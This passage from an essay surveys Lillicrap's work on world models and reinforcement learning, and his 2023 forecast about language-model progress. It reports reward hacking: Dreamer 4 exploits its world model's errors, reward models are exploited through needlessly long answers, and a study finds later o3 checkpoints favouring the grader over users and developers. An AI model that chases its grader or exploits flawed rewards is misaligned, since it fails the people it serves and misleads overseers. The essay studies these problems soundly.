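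Dreamer 4 also followed a hand-written list of sub-tasks: mine ten logs, make planks, and so on up to the diamond. When the researchers removed the task instructions from the version without RL, its success rate at obtaining the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. VPT had no such instructions, so the world model accounts for less of the gap between the two than the table suggests.

In a separate experiment, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how many of the recordings needed action labels. They scored the model's predictions on a scale where 0% matched a model trained with no labels and 100% matched one trained with all of them. With labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When they withheld all labels from two parts of the game that look very different from the main world, the model reached 76% and 80% there. This suggests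 that a robot's model could learn mostly from ordinary web video, although the diamond agent used every label.

Lillicrap's 2018 warning still applied. Hafner told Chauhan that the agent, while training in imagination, had tried to make pickaxes from a type of rock that can't be used for them in the real game. No human player had tried this, so the recordings contained no failures to learn from, and the model produced a pickaxe. To discourage this, the training penalises the policy for moving too far from human behaviour. The penalty is similar to the second remedy on Lillicrap's slide, since it limits how far the agent can go on the model's predictions alone. Hafner said that in unpublished tests, a few rounds of real play made the model much harder to exploit.

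To test the model itself, a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who spends half a minute inside a house may come out to a different landscape. Hafner and colleagues described the model as "far from a full clone of the game" and listed inaccurate inventory predictions among its faults.

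### What model errors cost

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, worked out how far a policy's real return can differ from its imagined one. If ε_rew is the largest error in predicted rewards and ε_dyn the largest error in predicted next states, the difference is at most:

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

The L terms measure sensitivity. L_f limits how much a small difference in the present state can grow in one step, and L_r and L_π do the same for the reward and the policy. If γ is 0.9 and L_r and L_π are both 1, the formula multiplies reward errors by 10. It multiplies errors in predicting the next state by 33 if L_f is 0.25, and by 180 if L_f is 0.5.

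The result holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which is a severe restriction. A cup that stays where it is has an L_f of 1, which is enough to break the condition in this example. In the researchers' tests, the bound was typically about 65 times larger than the real difference even when the condition held. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting how well an agent like Dreamer will do.

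Their experiment on data is more informative, although it used a small artificial environment. Ten times as much data cut the error in predicted rewards by a factor of about nine, but the error in predicted next states by only about a fifth. If larger systems behave similarly, the hard part of imagination training will be learning how the world changes, and more data alone will improve that only slowly.

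### Genie 4

Google's Genie 4 prioritizes breadth over precision. It generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image, and users can change the scene while they explore it. In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gangwar (2026) reported Genie 4's launch on 28 October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers.

The developers hope agents will learn new skills in such worlds. In one robotics demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a language model writes a plan for a robot and Genie 4 simulates the steps. The page gives no success rates for agents trained this way, but it lists some limits. Objects can change or drift over time, interactions between several agents are hard to model, and a session lasts around a minute.

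A minute is far less than the 20 minutes an experienced player needs to find a diamond, but this may matter less than it seems, because Dreamer also learns long tasks from short imagined sequences. Accuracy is probably the bigger obstacle. An agent trained in Genie 4 could exploit a drifting object just as Dreamer 4 exploited the missing pickaxe failures, and most invented worlds have no real version in which to test the agent.

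### Whether general agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved a version of the claim in their title. Lillicrap is not one of the four authors, but the result bears directly on his research. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most:

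√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a firm push tips the cup 20% of the time, and a robot planning for 100 pushes must choose between the goal that the cup tips more than k times and the goal that it tips k times or fewer. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch when k is near 20, so the switching point can be used to estimate the probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula puts the estimate within about 6 percentage points of the true 20%.

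The proof relies on strong assumptions: the agent must see the complete state of its environment, the rules must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. A real robot sees only what its camera shows, and it cannot reverse some actions, such as breaking a cup. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action do not need a world model. However, the method worked in a small test environment with 20 states even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the result may hold even when some assumptions are not met exactly.

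The theorem establishes that the agent has implicit knowledge, however it was trained. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. They still think the result favours explicit models. They argue that if an agent has to learn a model anyway, model-free training loses one of its main attractions, and that an explicit model is easier to inspect and to plan with.

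One could equally conclude the opposite, that engineers have less reason to build a world model separately if training on enough different goals always produces one. The theorem does not settle which reading is right, because it does not cover how much experience each kind of training needs. The better argument for an explicit model is Dreamer's twentyfold reduction in the experience needed. This argument is strongest in robotics, where real experience is slow and expensive to collect.

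## His 2023 argument that language models need no breakthrough

Lillicrap made his clearest forecast about AI in his Harvard talk of 19 May 2023. Some researchers at the time thought language models had reached a plateau, Lillicrap wrote in the abstract, while others expected general intelligence within a couple of years. He put the question of artificial general intelligence (AGI) aside and argued only that "rapid progress in model capabilities will continue without the need for a breakthrough". His reasoning went roughly like this:

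1. The systems that mastered Go and StarCraft first learned from databases of games, and RL then improved them over many rounds.
2. Developers train language models in a similar way. A model pretrains on internet text, learns to follow instructions, and then improves by optimising human preferences.
3. That last stage had barely started. Compared with model-based RL, "optimization of language models is in its infancy", so researchers already had clear experiments to try.
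4. Nobody had run those experiments yet because the models were large and the rewards came from human judgements, so they needed a great deal of computation and coordination between people.
5. The economic incentives were strong enough that researchers would overcome these obstacles.

He concluded that capabilities would probably keep improving quickly, and that this called for more investment in AI safety research, policy and governance.

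The argument depends on how closely training a language model resembles training a game player.

### Imitation first, then RL

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described an agent called AlphaStar that first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a "league" of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. By the end it ranked above 99.8% of players. Lillicrap is one of the paper's 42 authors.

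The human games gave AlphaStar a starting point and also guided it during RL. It could earn rewards for following a strategy from a human game, and it was penalized when its choices drifted from those of the version trained by imitation. It had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and had to take thousands of actions before learning whether it had won. In the 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

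AlphaStar is therefore a good precedent for imitation followed by RL, but a poor one for model-based RL because it used neither tree search nor a world model.

Lillicrap had also tried combining imitation and RL on ordinary computer tasks. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to use a keyboard and mouse on 104 small browser tasks, such as booking a flight or forwarding an email. Lillicrap is the last author and one of four people credited with conceiving the project. The researchers collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours in all, and trained the agent with both methods at the same time.

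The agent matched the average human score across the tasks. On the flight-booking task, the agent and the human participants both scored 0.87, while an agent trained only by imitation scored zero. But the agent scored about zero on a task that required typing commands into a terminal, where people scored 0.88. Its performance fell by 75% when the researchers gave it only the screen image, without the web page's underlying structure. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between conditions mean little.

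Other researchers had proposed the same combination years earlier, but got poor results with 17 hours of demonstrations. The field then turned to more specialised methods. Humphreys and colleagues found that the main thing missing was data. With about six hours of demonstrations, the agent did no better than with RL alone, and its scores kept rising as demonstrations were added, up to the full dataset. They said their approach was not "on the cutting edge of algorithmic novelty". Fifteen months before the Harvard talk, they used an experiment to make much the same argument, that a problem which had seemed to need new ideas mostly needed more data.

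They also described the demonstrations as a one-time cost, which was partly right. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) reused about 1.3 million of them for a different agent. However, its researchers removed the low-scoring ones and could convert only 81% of the rest to that agent's controls.

### What "model-based" could mean for a language model

The RL researcher Sergey Levine wrote in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that a language model "models people", or more literally the buttons they press on keyboards. A tutoring program could use such a model to predict how a student would respond to several explanations, then choose the most promising one. The language model would then be a world model, with the student as the environment.

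Solving a maths problem requires no such prediction. If the state is the reasoning written so far and an action is the next step, the next state is the old text with the new step added. The program can compute this exactly, as AlphaGo could compute the result of a move from the rules of Go. The hard part is judging whether the reasoning is going well.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, took this approach. Lillicrap is fifth of the seven authors. They based the method on AlphaZero, and used a language model both to propose steps and to evaluate them. At each point, the search follows the step with the highest score:

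score = Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the estimated value of the step, p is the probability the language model gives it, N is how many times the search has visited the current point, and n is how many times it has tried the step. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 16. A step with Q = 0.5, p = 0.6 and 11 earlier tries scores 0.7. A step with Q = 0.4, p = 0.3 and 2 earlier tries scores 0.8, so the search explores it next even though its estimated value is lower.

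The values depend on whether the final answer is correct and how confident the model is that the reasoning so far is right. After the search, Xie and colleagues pair the best and worst steps at each depth and train the model to make the better one more probable. The improved model then runs the next search. They proved, in a simplified setting, that without this repetition, when all the comparisons come from an old model, the new one can get stuck on a bad answer that the old model almost never produced, because no comparison ranks that answer as worse.

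They tested the method on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 75.9 | 28.9 |
| Comparing whole answers, repeated | 79.7 | 32.9 |
| Tree search with the initial model only | 79.9 | 31.9 |
| Tree search, repeated | 80.7 | 32.2 |
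| Tree search, repeated, with worked solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 |

Most of the gain in maths came from preference training, and tree search added little. Without worked solutions, tree search scored one point higher than comparing whole answers on GSM8K and slightly lower on MATH. It helped much more on a test of common sense, raising the score from 63.1% to 74.8%, but the model scored 79.3% when trained to answer without any reasoning.

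The weak point was probably how the model evaluated its own steps. When Xie and colleagues left out the example answer on MATH, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating good reasoning from bad. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, could rely on a value function learned from a vast number of games whose results were certain.

### Rewards that training can exploit

The comparison with games is weakest on this point. The rules of Go determine who has won, so an agent cannot raise its reward without winning more games. A language model trained on human preferences instead optimises a second model's prediction of what people will like. Developers usually fit that reward model to pairs of answers, using the formula:

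P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, for example, A's reward r should be about one point higher than B's. But the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and can be wrong about unfamiliar answers. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Lillicrap co-signed, gives the example of a model that learns to write long answers because they score well, even when the extra length helps nobody. Lillicrap's 2018 warning about world models applies here too, since more optimisation finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

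One answer is to use rewards that a computer can check. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), which lists Lillicrap as fourteenth of 15 authors, provides such rewards for 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. If the task is to text Jane, a short program checks the phone's message database for the right message. Each task's names, dates and other details vary at random, so an agent can practise many versions. The best agent tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80.0%.

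Rawles and colleagues argued that human judges are too slow to do this work at scale and that language models are not fully reliable judges. But a programmed check covers only what its author thought to include. One that looks only for the message to Jane would also pass an agent that texted ten other people. The random changes are limited too. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), AndroidWorld doesn't systematically vary features such as the apps' appearance, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could cope with a redesign.

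A correct check also doesn't guarantee that the model learns to pursue the task for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. The result comes from a single run, and safety training might reduce the effect, but it suggests that the RL Lillicrap expected to drive progress can also teach models to do whatever their grader favors.

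### David Silver's case for learning from experience

AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case for Lillicrap's argument because it outplayed the original AlphaGo without learning from human games. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, thinks other AI systems should also learn from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by "learning predominantly from experience". In *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit".

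Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported Silver's view that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that going further needs "a different type of method". Kahn illustrated this constraint with a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Human raters might have trained the program not to play it.

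Silver has kept to this position. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Three of the six new co-founders worked with him on AlphaStar. Sutton was more cautious in his May 2026 lecture, where, according to The Tech, he said "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede language models.

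AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a random game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the program something to learn from. A language model would learn almost nothing from producing random text. A program guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments would produce a particular ten-item answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Language is closer to StarCraft in this respect, and human data is very useful for getting started.

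Human data could still limit how far a model ultimately gets, which is Silver's main concern. Lillicrap's claim was about whether progress would continue, so both could be right. Checkable rewards also bring their views closer, because a model trained first on human text can then earn a reward for a correct proof that no human rater would have liked.

### How the forecast has held up

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, 16 months after the Harvard talk. A reasoning model is a language model that RL has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave unusually direct evidence for Lillicrap's claim that the RL stage had a lot of room to improve. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used RL to train a pretrained model, with automatic checks of its answers and no human examples of reasoning.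 The model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Progress since then has been fast. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on their test of abstract visual puzzles. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to a statement from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It is hard to say how much of this progress came from RL, because larger models, better data and more computing time for each answer probably contributed too.

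Lillicrap was clearly right that rapid progress would continue. Whether it needed a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists scaling models and data separately from "technological paradigm shifts", and reasoning models arguably belong to both categories. Their training combines pretraining, RL and a score for success, all of which AlphaStar had used by 2019. But the discovery that this training could teach a model to reason at length changed what language models could do and how companies use their computation. Lillicrap's forecast holds up well if a breakthrough means a new learning principle. Reasoning models were probably a breakthrough if the term covers any change of method that opens up a large new source of progress, though they followed the direction he had described.

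He was less right about some details. He expected companies to pay to coordinate human feedback on a large scale. They did spend heavily, but automatic checks also made much of that feedback unnecessary. The model-based part of his argument has less support. DeepSeek's researchers tried tree search while developing R1 but couldn't make it work well at scale, so their successful method was closer to AlphaStar's than to AlphaGo's.

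The abstract also included no benchmark or date, so the forecast was hard to disprove. But it did rule out a plateau, which many researchers in 2023 expected.

### Safety and governance

Lillicrap devotes one sentence of the abstract to calling for investment in safety, policy and governance. The call follows from his forecast, because faster improvement in capabilities leaves less time to prepare. He names no particular research or policy, and he has written little else on the subject.

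The main addition is the 2025 paper by Stanczak and colleagues, on which Lillicrap is thirteenth of 17 authors. They compare a reward function to a contract between a developer and a model. No contract can cover every situation, but social norms, economic incentives and laws fill the gaps. They want developers to use similar mechanisms for language models. For example, a model might suggest an evening at a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is prohibited, because nobody thought to cover that case in training. A model that understood local norms could avoid the mistake without a specific rule.

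They argue that the gaps are also an opportunity to let the people affected help decide how a model should behave. They deliberately left out technical details, so the paper offers a direction for research but no tested method. Lillicrap may not share all of its priorities, but like the Harvard abstract, it treats safety as partly a matter for institutions. It also describes how a language model's reward can be wrong, a problem that his 2023 comparison with Go left out.
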